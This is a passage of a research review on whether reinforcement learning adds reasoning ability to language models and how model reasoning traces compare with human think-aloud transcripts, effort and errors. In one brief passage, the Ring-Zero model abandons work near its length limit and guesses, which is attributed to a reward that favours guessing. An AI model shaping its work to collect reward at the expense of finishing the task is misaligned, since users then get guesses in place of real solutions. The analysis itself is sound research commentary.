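Zhang and colleagues intervened on individual tokens. At each position, they compared the base model's most probable token with the trained model's. If the two matched, the base model sampled as usual. If they differed, the program inserted the trained model's token. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. The hybrid's answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so there were some 250 interventions per answer, each of which can change everything after it.

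The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright, I have this problem", and making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. Presumably the word steers it towards text in which people work through problems carefully. The later interventions added another 5.2 percentage points. Inserting the base model's own most likely token at the same positions added only 1.5, so most of that benefit came from the specific tokens from the trained model.

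The word "Wait" is a good test of whether frequency alone matters. The trained model wrote it about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. After adjusting for answer length, the increase is still roughly ninefold. Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce the benefit by inserting "Wait" into the base model's answers according to fixed rules. Inserting it whenever the model wrote a section heading straight after a formula cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Inserting it wherever it was among the five most probable tokens cut accuracy to 6.3%, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong.

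Amplifying a reflective word regardless of context therefore made a model perform worse, even though its trained version used the same word heavily and did well. This supports the view that training teaches a model when to reflect, rather than just to reflect more, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reflection. In the hybrid's successful answers to problems that the base model had failed sixteen times, three-quarters of the changes were to ordinary content words, and only about 2% involved openings and pauses such as "Alright" and "Wait". A direct test would keep only the reflective changes, in the places where the trained model made them, and compare the results with those from the same number of reflective changes placed by rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest this experiment but didn't run it.

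Their hybrid also complicates Yue and colleagues' conclusion. At k = 256, the base and trained models solved similar shares of the AIME problems, 61.6% and 61.4%, but the hybrid solved 67.5%. Only its lead over the trained model is statistically reliable, though its lead over the base model comes close. One likely reason the hybrid beat the trained model is that its answers were more varied. In sixteen answers to a problem, the trained model averaged 3.2 distinct openings, compared with 9.7 for the hybrid and 15.6 for the base model. Reinforcement learning may teach useful choices but also make a model's attempts so alike that the benefit doesn't show up in pass@256.

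### Evidence for more than amplification

Longer training on more varied problems has produced better results at large k. *ProRL* (2025), from NVIDIA, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and periodically reset the reference copy that keeps the model from drifting. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains tended to be largest where the starting model was weakest. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve, but it doesn't show where reflection came from, because the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces.

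*Reasoning or Memorization?* includes a similar result on its fresh calculations. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B came to score higher on a single attempt than it had on the best of sixteen attempts before training. Llama did not. However, ordinary amplification could easily produce this result, because sixteen attempts are too few to reliably reveal rare successes. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has only a 28% chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen.

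Real pretraining data are too large and too poorly documented to be sure what a base model has seen. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing functions that transform strings of letters. They first taught a model to apply each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying two functions in sequence. The model learned to handle pairs it hadn't practised and chains of more than two. The skill also carried over to a different task for which the model had learned only the separate steps. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not produce these abilities.

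Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to meeting the test for combining, because the researchers controlled which parts the model knew and could hold back particular combinations. The composition is simple and the problems require it, so the result falls far short of showing a model discovering on its own that it should check its work. But the result does refute the general claim that reinforcement learning can only make existing sequences more frequent.

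Experiments with controlled pretraining help explain why other studies found little beyond amplification. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue trained models from scratch on synthetic problems built from known operations, and varied each stage of training separately. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the new problems were slightly beyond what the model could already do reliably. Skills transferred to an unfamiliar setting only if pretraining had included examples of that setting, but about 1% of the data was enough. With the same amount of compute, adding mid-training worked better than reinforcement learning alone.

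Reinforcement learning may amplify a style already in the training data rather than create a new one. *Echo Chamber* (2025) trained models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical data in different formats, and found that reinforcement learning made one of these formats dominate the models' answers. In a single run, a model could easily learn to combine known operations into a new procedure while writing it out in a style from its earlier training data.

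Problems far beyond a model's ability present a different difficulty, because when every answer in a group is wrong, there is no reward to learn from. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this over three rounds of training. In each round, they found problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on teacher-written traces for twenty of them, and then applied GRPO. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points across five models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Reinforcement learning was needed to consolidate the new problem-solving ability, but the missing strategies probably came from the teacher.

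### A trillion parameters

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than R1-Zero. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero-RL to a base model with a trillion parameters. After the first stage of training, Ring-2.5-1T-Zero scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. Early in training, pass@1 and pass@1024 both rose. Later, pass@1024 levelled off while pass@1 kept rising. Tang and colleagues call the early phase discovery and the later one sharpening, and suggest that the two sides of the debate have been describing different stages of one process.

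The two phases are a useful observation, but a rise in pass@1024 is not enough to establish "discovery", because the figure also rises when training makes a rare success more common. Some of the early rise could also come from the model learning to finish answers in the format the reward required. Tang and colleagues describe the discovered patterns as "dormant" in the base model and call pretraining a rigid upper bound on what zero-RL can achieve. Discovery as they describe it is closer to amplification than to acquiring something new.

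They also report that self-verification, parallel approaches and other "advanced cognitive behaviors" emerged spontaneously. In one trace, the model finds the volume of liquid in a horizontal tank, compares the result with a known formula and then rechecks its integral. But the evidence for emergence consists of example traces, and without rates from the base model they don't show which of the four senses of "produced" applies. A smaller model, with 104 billion parameters, needed an extra hand-designed reward before it verified its work and structured its answers. The larger base model may have had more of these habits from the start, as Qwen did on Countdown.

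Some of the examples seem to be inherited from pretraining. The model writes "brain fart" and "nailed it", phrases that Tang and colleagues tentatively trace to internet forums. Under the heading "Genius Idea", it proposes to clear a chessboard by flipping the first row and then the first column. This would not work because it would leave most of the board untouched.

The reward is a more plausible source of the behaviour that Tang and colleagues call "context anxiety". They say that as the model nears what it treats as its length limit, it abandons a long derivation and guesses. An unfinished answer gets no reward and a guess might get some, so reinforcement learning would favour guessing even if the base model seldom did it. In the printed example, the model stops counting triangles in a grid and writes that it will guess "given the time I've invested". The incentive explains why the model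 guesses but not why it gives this excuse, which sounds like something a tired person would write.

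## Comparing traces with people thinking aloud

A model may write like a tired person without behaving like one. To check whether it does, researchers need records of people working on the same problems, but most claims about humanlike reasoning lack them. For example, the Kwaipilot team based its comparison with human cognition on a keyword search of its own model's answers.

The gap extends beyond reasoning models. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) object that a surprising number of tests are presented as measuring humanlike performance "without any human data at all". They gave 117 people questions from nine common tests of social and common-sense reasoning, and on average the participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. A model that always gave the official answer would therefore have disagreed with participants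 about 30% of the time.

### What a fair comparison needs

People and models should get the same problems under similar conditions, including similar instructions and practice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists differences in instructions and practice among the common mismatches. The same coding scheme has to cover both sets of transcripts, and the coder has to be about equally accurate on each.

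Success rates also matter, because someone who is stuck talks differently from someone who has found the answer. If the people fail most of the problems and the models solve most of them, differences between the people's transcripts and the models' traces may only reflect the difference in success rates.

People thinking aloud say less than they think, especially when a step has become automatic, while models write everything down without effort, often as if for a reader. A step missing from a person's transcript may still have happened, so a low count in people's transcripts is weaker evidence than a high one.

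Even so, what people say reveals something about how they think. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026), 72 people talked through a series of gambles before choosing. A language model then proposed formulas to explain each person's choices, with or without the transcripts. The formulas proposed with transcripts fitted held-out choices better on average, though the transcripts helped for only about 60% of participants.

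### Twenty-eight elements

The fullest comparison so far comes from Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They drew 28 elements of reasoning from the psychological literature, in four groups:

- four properties that should hold throughout, such as logical coherence
- five "meta-cognitive controls", with which a reasoner monitors and directs the work, such as goal management and self-awareness (judging one's own knowledge and abilities)
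- seven ways of organising information, such as in sequence, in a hierarchy or by cause and effect
- twelve operations, such as verification, backtracking and forward chaining (reasoning from known facts towards the goal)

GPT-4.1 scored each element in each trace as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2). The latest version of the paper covers about 192,000 traces from 18 models, but the human comparison uses a smaller set. The researchers wrote 30 new problems: ten arithmetic story problems, ten that ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten case analyses, which have no single right answer. They recruited 240 people online to think aloud while working on them and got 1,346 usable transcripts from 236 people. They also collected one trace per problem from each of 15 models.

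One of the diagnosis problems concerns a friend who is warm in person but takes a day or two to answer texts. The problem is addressed to "you", and one participant answered in the first person, saying that "timely texting is important to me". OLMo-3-7B instead wrote about "the situation the user described". This difference probably comes from the model's role as an assistant, though the two may also reason differently.

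Longer traces contain more elements, so Kargupta and colleagues adjusted for length:

adjusted score = score × log(368) / log(words in the trace),

where 368 is the median length of all the traces. The correction is gentle. It multiplies the scores of a typical human transcript (326 words) by 1.02 and those of a typical model trace (475 words) by 0.96.

After this adjustment, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' traces. Only two were more common in people's, self-awareness by 7.5% and context awareness (attending to one's circumstances and to other people) by 21.6%. The models therefore show nearly all the elements, but this is a weak similarity to people, since a good textbook solution would also show most of them.

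### Separating people from failure

The models answered correctly about twice as often as the people. GPT-4.1 judged 507 of the 1,346 human answers correct, or 38%. The published averages imply that about 79% of the models' traces were correct, since their mean verification score was 0.79 in correct traces, 0.21 in incorrect ones and 0.67 overall.

The table therefore splits some scores by outcome. The figures for coherence, self-awareness and context awareness in the last column come from subtracting the differences that Kargupta and colleagues report.

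| Element | People, correct | Models, correct | People, incorrect | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.94 | 1.02 | 1.77 |
| Sequential organisation | 1.50 | 1.89 | 0.84 | 1.56 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Self-awareness | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Context awareness | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

People showed more self-awareness than the models overall, but the models were slightly ahead among correct traces. People's lead came from their failures, in which they said things like "I am not good at this type of problems." Models scored 67% higher than people on sequential organisation overall, but only 26% higher when both were right. The lead in context awareness appears both overall and among correct traces.

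Splitting by outcome shows that some of the main differences depend on who got more answers right. The comparison still isn't fully fair, because people and models may have succeeded on different problems.

### Failing coherently

People often become audibly less coherent when their reasoning fails, while models may still write connected prose. Coherence falls from 1.81 to 1.02 when people fail, but barely changes when models do. On case analyses, GPT-4.1 rated coherence as clearly present in 54% of the human transcripts and 99% of the models' traces, so coherence could hardly distinguish the models' good answers from their bad ones.

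The mix of problems could explain part of the human drop of 0.79, but it can't easily explain all of it. People were less coherent on case analyses than on story problems whatever the outcome, and they may also have failed more of the case analyses. The difference between the two problem types is only 0.37, though.

Some answers may have been marked as failures because the speaker was incoherent. For open-ended problems, an answer counted as correct if GPT-4.1 rated it at least as good as a reference answer. Each person's answer was taken from the transcript, so someone who gave a sensible diagnosis but rambled may have been marked down for rambling. The story problems would give a cleaner test because they have definite answers.

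### Monitoring when nothing can be checked

Kargupta and colleagues also measured how the scores changed from story problems to case analyses.

| Element | Change in people | Change in models |
|---|---|---|
| Goal management | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Self-awareness | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Evaluation of overall progress | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Verification of steps | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Forward chaining | −0.72 | −0.64 |

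When a problem had no fixed procedure, people kept track of their goals and their own limits slightly more than on other problems, while models did so less than on other problems. Both groups evaluated and verified less, but the drop was much larger in the models. Step-by-step reasoning fell about equally in both, so the models' decline wasn't larger than people's on every measure.

Comparing changes has an advantage over comparing levels when people don't voice all of their checks. If they leave half unspoken on every kind of problem, their totals will be too low, but the direction of change will still be right. The sizes of the changes are less trustworthy because people voiced less checking than models to begin with, so their checking had less room to fall. That difference can't explain the first two rows, where people and models moved in opposite directions.

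This evidence is relevant because a strategy is defined as something a solver uses selectively. People and models both monitor themselves selectively, but Kargupta and colleagues' interpretation is that people do so more when they are uncertain, and models when an answer can be recomputed.

### Building before representing

Experts tend to work out what kind of problem they have before they start solving it. Kargupta and colleagues looked for this pattern by recording which elements follow or contain others in each trace. In the larger collection, the models most often began with forward chaining, which came first in 36% of traces on routine algorithmic problems and 45% of those on diagnoses. In the sequence most strongly associated with success, the model began with selective attention, picking out the features that mattered.

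An early version of the paper, from November 2025, includes two responses to the mutilated checkerboard problem. A participant found the colour argument and finished in 166 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 took 7,632. The model began by listing squares along the diagonal and wrongly colouring them alternately. It later reached the right conclusion while still asserting that there were equal numbers of black and white squares.

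In the larger study, people and models started some problems in the same way. On the story problems given to both, successful sequences from both groups started with forward chaining. On the case analyses, typical sequences from both groups started with logical coherence alongside selective attention. Across the shared problems, successful people and successful models had five of seven elements in common. The study's main contrast is between successful and typical traces from models, and it doesn't support the inference that people represent the problem first and models don't.

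### Who checked the labels

All of these results depend on GPT-4.1's labels. To develop its instructions, two people scored a pilot set of transcripts from 18 participants, and the researchers kept the lower score wherever the two disagreed. The same two people then reviewed GPT-4.1's labels and reasons over several rounds. This is a sensible way to write instructions, but it doesn't test them independently. The paper doesn't report how well GPT-4.1 and people agreed on new traces. The moderate agreement it does report (0.593) is for a different task, a survey of which elements research papers study.

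The missing figure matters because a judge can make different mistakes on different kinds of text, as Kou and colleagues found when their judge reversed a trend. Here the people's transcripts are automatically transcribed speech, full of fragments, while the models' are fluent prose. A judge that rates fluent text as more coherent would by itself produce the contrast between the groups, though this explanation would also need to account for why people's coherence depends so much on whether they succeed.

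The paper's results on abstraction and hierarchical organisation also reversed between versions. In the early version, people labelled a small sample and found abstraction strongly present in 54% of human traces and 36% of models'. The abstract described people as nesting ideas hierarchically and models as chaining them forward. In the latest version, with GPT-4.1 as the coder, models score higher than people on both abstraction (0.79 to 0.49) and hierarchical organisation (0.90 to 0.34). The problems and participants changed as well, so the coder may not be the cause of the reversal. Conclusions about particular elements should stay provisional until people label a sample of the new transcripts without seeing GPT-4.1's suggestions.

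### People playing the Game of 24

Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, coded more concrete data, the moves people made. They recruited 640 people to think aloud while combining four numbers to make 24 with ordinary arithmetic. A language model turned each transcript into a graph of the combinations the person considered, in order. Two of the researchers coded 50 trials by hand for comparison. Their codings matched each other more closely than any language model's matched theirs, but the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came fairly close. It coded the whole set in under two hours, while a person would have needed about 816 hours.

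Another 60 people played without being asked to talk. They solved 53% of the problems, compared with 49% for people thinking aloud on the same problems, and were about seven seconds faster. The same problems were hard for both groups, so talking seems to have slowed people down without changing how they searched. Silence was a bigger problem, because the researchers discarded 1,240 of 6,400 trials in which the participant said nothing relevant, even though a program prompted anyone who went quiet.

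People favoured the same two- and three-step sequences far more than a program making random legal moves did. They also neglected division. On problems that required it, such as making 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6 as 6 / (1 − 3/4), they succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 59% on other problems. Nearly half of those who failed such a problem had never tried dividing.

People rarely worked backwards. They set a subgoal, such as "Can I make 12?", in 9% of trials, and 58% of people never set one. Trials with one subgoal ended in success more often than trials with none (65% versus 53%), though this difference was weaker or absent when other language models did the coding.

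This experiment tested only people, but it provides a human baseline for claims about models that played a similar game. Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama on Countdown, a more general version of the same game. Two of their four "cognitive behaviours" were subgoal setting and backward chaining, and a model that did either in nearly every answer would be unlike most of these players. Reinforcement learning made both less common in one version of Llama, which may have moved the model closer to people. This is only a conjecture because the two studies count subgoals differently, but it shows how a human baseline can change the interpretation of a result.

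### A model asked to sound like a student

If the models' polish were only a matter of style, asking for a different style might remove it. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used 630 remarks that ten students made while working through chemistry problems with tutoring software. They gave GPT-4.1 the preceding remark and told it to continue as a novice would.

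After a student said only "Two atoms", the model began, "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step," and went on to a complete solution. Its remarks were longer than the students' and followed much more closely from what came before. Giving it the problem and the student's earlier work strengthened both tendencies. Its remarks scored only 0.16 to 0.19 for similarity to the students', on a scale where identical meaning scores 1. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two students' remarks would be.

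GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students. They got about 36% of steps right, but its average estimate of their chance of success was 69%, rising to 83% with the extra information. The size of the overestimate depended heavily on how the researchers asked. It was less than six points when GPT-4.1 saw only the last remark and answered yes or no instead of giving a probability.

This result is evidence about imitation, since GPT-4.1 wasn't solving problems for itself in a reasoning trace. Ten students are also a narrow sample of people. But the result fits the coherent failures in Kargupta and colleagues' traces, and it suggests that a brief instruction to think like a learner doesn't make a model sound like one.

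### The shared source

Models learn from text that people wrote, so we should expect them to produce phrases such as "let me check" whether or not they reason as people do. Similar wording is therefore weak evidence of humanlike reasoning.

Suppose "let me check" would appear in a model's traces with probability 0.95 if the model reasoned as people do, and 0.90 if it had only learned how people write. Finding the phrase would multiply the odds in favour of humanlike reasoning by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Finding a feature with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10 would multiply the odds by six.

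Features of the second kind are ones that finished writing tends to leave out. Borchers and colleagues trace GPT-4.1's polish to training data full of expert solutions, which omit the hesitation and dead ends that produced them. Hesitant phrasing alone isn't enough, because forum posts contain plenty of it and DeepSeek deliberately gave R1 a conversational voice. What a solver does on unfamiliar problems is more informative:

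- **Order.** Does the model, like people, exhaust addition and multiplication before it thinks of dividing?
- **Timing.** Does it check straight after a risky step, or only once it has an answer?
- **Reaction to failure.** After a dead end, does it go back one move, start again or repeat itself, and do people stuck at the same point do the same?

The problem itself can also make traces similar. Nobody can check an answer before having one, so any solver's traces will share some of their order with people's. Kargupta and colleagues suggest this as a reason why people and models succeed with the same elements. Researchers can account for this by including a simple search program in the comparison, as Wurgaft and colleagues did with random moves. A humanlike model should resemble people more than the program does. Including people's finished written solutions would also help. If the model's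 traces resembled thinking aloud where the two kinds of human record differ, copying from finished solutions would be a poor explanation for the resemblance.

### The same comparison before and after training

These studies examined only models that had finished training. Of the fifteen models that Kargupta and colleagues compared with people, none was a base model, and at least six had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, so the fifteen are far from independent cases. This evidence therefore does not show that reinforcement learning caused either the similarities or the differences between the models and people.

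Kargupta and colleagues say the drop in checking on open-ended problems is consistent with models having learned to verify through rewards that depend on a checkable answer. But worked solutions in pretraining data probably contain more explicit checks than essays about difficult cases do, so a base model might show the same drop. To find out, researchers could give the 30 problems to one model before and after zero-RL, code its traces alongside people's, and measure how the distance from the human pattern changes. Kargupta and colleagues propose applying their taxonomy to successive stages of training but haven't yet done so.

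A before-and-after comparison exists for people's choices, though not for their spoken reasoning. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. They measured the probability each model gave to each person's actual response, and scored the models so that lower is better. A model that gives the response a probability of 0.5 scores −ln(0.5), or 0.69, and one that gives it 0.25 scores 1.39.

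Reasoning models predicted people's behavior worse than their base models did, by an average of 0.14 standard deviations. Models trained to follow instructions were worse by 0.11. The differences were small but appeared in almost every pair of models, and they were largest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. Further training doesn't always have this effect. A model fine-tuned on people's choices predicted their behavior better, even in new experiments.

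"Reasoning" training in this study can include imitation as well as reinforcement learning, so the rewards didn't necessarily cause the loss. Still, if such training generally made models more like people, we would expect the opposite result. A model's way of working through a problem could become more humanlike while its answers became less so, but nobody has yet tested this by comparing traces from before and after reinforcement learning with think-aloud transcripts.

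## Comparing effort, errors and brain activity

Models can learn people's phrases from text, but few texts record how long someone spent on a problem or what their brain was doing. Researchers have therefore compared models with people on effort, errors and brain activity, which depend little on borrowed wording. But as with reasoning traces, the results can match just because people and models work on the same problems.

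### Tokens and seconds

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared how long people spent on reasoning problems with how many tokens models wrote before answering. They counted tokens because a model's running time depends mainly on its hardware, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. The seven tasks were arithmetic in numerals, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning and ARC, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. The main model was DeepSeek-R1, and five other open models gave similar results.

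Within each task, R1 tended to write more on the problems that took people longer, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.89 (Davidson, 2025, *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*). *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that these correlations averaged 0.57. It also reports a correlation of 0.97 across tasks between R1's average output length and people's average time.

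A correlation of 0.57 means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times, since 0.57² is 0.32. The much higher correlation of 0.97 is based on only seven averages. As one would expect, arithmetic was the least demanding task for both people and models, and ARC's grid puzzles were the most demanding.

### Difficulty as a common cause

The simplest explanation for the match is that harder problems need more work from any solver. Two solvers can then put more effort into the same problems even if their methods are quite different. For example, one child might add by counting out both numbers from zero, and another by counting up from the larger number. Over the 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, their step counts correlate at 0.86, which is near the top of the range for R1 and people.

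A strong correlation in effort means that people and language models put more work into the same problems. This is evidence that their reasoning is similar in function and, at best, loosely similar in the choices they make, but it doesn't guarantee that they use the same algorithm.

In 2026, PNAS, which had published the study, ran three letters criticising it. Marin Dujmović's *No deep insights into the alignment between human and deep learning reasoning processes* compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can have correlated behaviour without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match was still worth explaining. According to Hu and Wang's summary of the exchange, de Varda and colleagues placed the match at the "rational" level, which concerns how a system spends effort in response to a task, rather than the level of the algorithm.

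Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested whether the extra tokens affected accuracy. They ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on six of the tasks, removing its reasoning trace in one condition and using settings meant to shorten or lengthen it in others. Accuracy hardly changed in five of the six tasks. On a set of 12 sums, the model wrote about as much for one-digit numbers as for two-digit ones, although people took longer on the two-digit sums. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models learn from data in which harder problems come with longer demonstrations, and then reproduce those lengths.

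This is a problem for treating trace length as a measure of necessary work. It is less of a problem for the correlation itself, because people also spend time on easy problems without becoming more accurate, for example when they double-check a sum they already had right. In their reply, de Varda and colleagues maintained that traces are linked to accuracy and capture several sources of difficulty.

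The remaining letter, by Yueqing Hu, objected that a trace may be a kind of performance that doesn't represent the computation behind it. De Varda and colleagues answered that a trace's length can track human effort even if the trace isn't faithful. That is correct, but it limits what we can infer from length. R1 sometimes keeps writing long after a probe can decode its answer, and those tokens still count towards its "effort".

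### Setting the difficulty in advance

The common-cause explanation predicts that making a problem harder will slow people down and lengthen the models' traces. Davidson tested this on a task with no correct answer. 1,854 people and six reasoning models chose which of two invented social media posts more clearly broke a hate-speech policy. The choice is fairly easy if only one post contains a racist slur. If both contain the same slur, the decision depends on other details, such as the topic or the replies. When both posts used the same language, people took 31% longer and the models' traces were 51% to 306% longer.

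For individual decisions, the correlation between people's decision times and models' trace lengths was only 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged the results for each of the 28 combinations of language. Each combination covers nearly a thousand decisions on average, so averaging cancels out most of the variation specific to one person or one pair of posts. The same kinds of comparison are clearly hard for both people and models, but a model's trace length on one pair of posts is a poor guide to how long a particular person took.

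Because Davidson set the difficulty beforehand, the result is good evidence that difficulty affects both measures. It also makes it less plausible that the models were reproducing the lengths of memorised answers, though Davidson acknowledges that they may still have learned a general tendency to write more about ambiguous comparisons. The result supports the claim that people and models put more effort into the same problems, but any solver that consults more information when the obvious clue fails would show the same pattern.

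### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang tested whether the match depends on the model's reasoning effort. They ran two GPT-OSS models on six of de Varda's tasks at low, medium and high effort. The average correlation with people's times stayed between 0.51 and 0.52 at every setting.

However, the effort setting barely changed the traces. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as many tokens at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang had said in their method that an unchanged correlation would be "uninformative" in that case, because it would only reflect a failed manipulation. They then argued that the setting works as an upper limit, and that training fixes how a model spreads its effort below that limit. That may be right, but an unchanged correlation is weak evidence of robustness when the traces hardly changed. The statistical tests were also inconclusive, favouring "no difference" by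 a factor of about 2.4, below the 3 that conventionally counts as moderate evidence.

Vankov and colleagues' low, medium and high settings have the same problem. Their argument therefore depends mostly on their removal of the trace, which was a real change.

Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are more useful. They compared easier and harder sums in four ways, such as two numbers against three, or sums with and without a carry. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more on the harder sums. Those 47 include most of the comparisons between one-digit and two-digit numbers, where Vankov and colleagues had found little difference on their smaller set. The 48 comparisons are far from independent, since they include the same sums at three settings that produced nearly the same traces.

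Most of this pattern follows from the sums themselves, because each extra number adds a step for people and models alike. However, a carry reliably slowed people down when the sum was in digits but not when it was in words, and the larger model's traces showed a similar pattern. Adding forty-seven and thirty-eight takes the same arithmetic in either format, so a match here would go beyond what the problem requires and count as likeness in choices and errors. The evidence for a match is still thin, because a clear effect in one format and an unclear effect in the other don't establish that the formats differ, and Hu and Wang didn't test that difference directly.

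### Giving up and carrying on

People and models can find the same problems hard but behave differently when they get stuck, and a correlation between their effort across puzzles would not show this difference. For example, both might spend longer on puzzle B than on puzzle A. On puzzle B, people who fail might give up after two minutes, while those who succeed work for four. Models that fail might write 20,000 tokens, while those that succeed write 10,000.

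In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (June 2026), Wang found roughly this pattern in data that de Varda and colleagues had released. On the same ARC puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts had traces about 26% longer than their successful ones. The failed traces also contained more hesitation words, such as "wait" and "hmm", relative to their length.

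In the raw data, people's successes and failures take about the same time because two effects nearly cancel out. On a given puzzle, people's failures are quicker than their successes, but people also fail more often on harder puzzles, which take longer.

Wang explains the contrast with a rule for when further thought is worthwhile:

value of another step = expected improvement in the outcome − cost of the step.

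A solver should continue while the expected improvement outweighs the drawbacks of continuing. It makes sense for a person who sees no way forward to stop, because they expect little improvement and have better things to do. When a model is trained with a reward only for correct answers, extra tokens reduce its reward little or not at all until it reaches the length limit, so even a small chance of success could justify continuing. But this can't fully explain why models write more when they are wrong, because DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, also did so on the relational problems, without a separate reasoning trace.

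The human result has other possible explanations. The data don't identify participants, so they can't rule out that careful people both worked longer and solved more puzzles. People's times also include drawing the answer on a grid, and adjusting for the number of edits cut the difference between success and failure roughly in half. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison on any one puzzle is between different models. It is unknown whether R1's own failures on a puzzle are longer than its successes.

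The pattern also varied by task. The difference on intuitive reasoning was in the same direction as on ARC, though it was not statistically reliable in humans. On relational reasoning, successes took longer than failures in both groups when Wang analysed them separately, but each model made only five to eight errors.

Part of searching like a person is giving up on an attempt when a person would. Wang's results suggest that the models don't do this, at least on ARC, although the puzzles that took them more effort also tended to take people more effort.

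### The same wrong answers

Comparing errors can reveal differences between solvers that comparing effort misses. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, collected data on both. Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for some facts. In one of the 160 problems, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The solver has to decide whether this was because Alec jumped up in front of everyone or because Alec's phone rang during a performance.

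The form of such a problem doesn't reveal how hard it is. Arthur describes this as an advantage over syllogisms, where a model could have learned that certain forms call for longer answers. Problem length did correlate strongly with people's times (0.67), presumably because longer problems take longer to read. After Arthur adjusted for problem length, trace length still correlated with the times of 120 participants at 0.23 to 0.55, depending on the reasoning model.

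For one small model, averaging the trace lengths from 25 attempts at each problem raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. Arthur attributes the increase to a form of sampling that lets models explore several reasoning paths. But averaging also reduces random variation in length, which would strengthen a correlation even if the model explored in the same way.

People and models also tended to fail on the same problems. Participants were right 82.5% of the time on problems that R1 solved and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Arthur argues that this makes memorisation unlikely, since a model that had memorised the test would score near the maximum. But people choosing between two options should get 50% right by guessing. They scored slightly below that on the problems R1 got wrong, so some of the official answers may be doubtful, as many were in Ying and colleagues' tests of common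 sense. On those problems, people and models would be disagreeing with the official answer rather than making the same mistake.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) gives stronger evidence because its experiments changed single words in a problem. If soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, both people and models correctly say the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, it should get colder, but many people and models get this wrong. Across 11 categories of everyday problem, 142 people averaged 71%. Gemma-4-12b, a small model from Google, averaged 61%, and its results by category had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. When the researchers repeated questions that another 70 people had got wrong, those people tended to make the same mistakes and would even justify them, which suggests the errors weren't just carelessness.

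Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models for the source of the match. They identified some neurons (individual units of the network) that responded to specific content, such as whether something lay north of Chicago or north of a painting, and others that responded to the abstract structure of the problem. When they disturbed the activity of each group, they found that the content neurons were disproportionately responsible for the models' resemblance to people.

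This is solid support for the claim that the models and people make similar choices and errors. It also gives causal evidence about the algorithm the models use, which is rare in this literature. The phrase "shared mechanisms" in the paper's subtitle goes beyond this evidence, because no one intervened on the participants' neurons. The conclusion that people rely on familiar content in the same way is inferred from their errors, which is reasonable given how often content affects human logic.

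### Finding the rule behind a mistake

Even when a person and a model give the same wrong answer, the answer doesn't show which rule each followed. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (November 2026), LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues tried to recover those rules for ARC puzzles. They started from a program that solved a puzzle correctly and had a language model suggest small edits. They kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the wrong grid that a person or a reasoning model had given. In one puzzle, the correct rule selects the least common object. A program that selects the rightmost object reproduces one of the wrong answers, and it also fits the first two worked examples but not the third.

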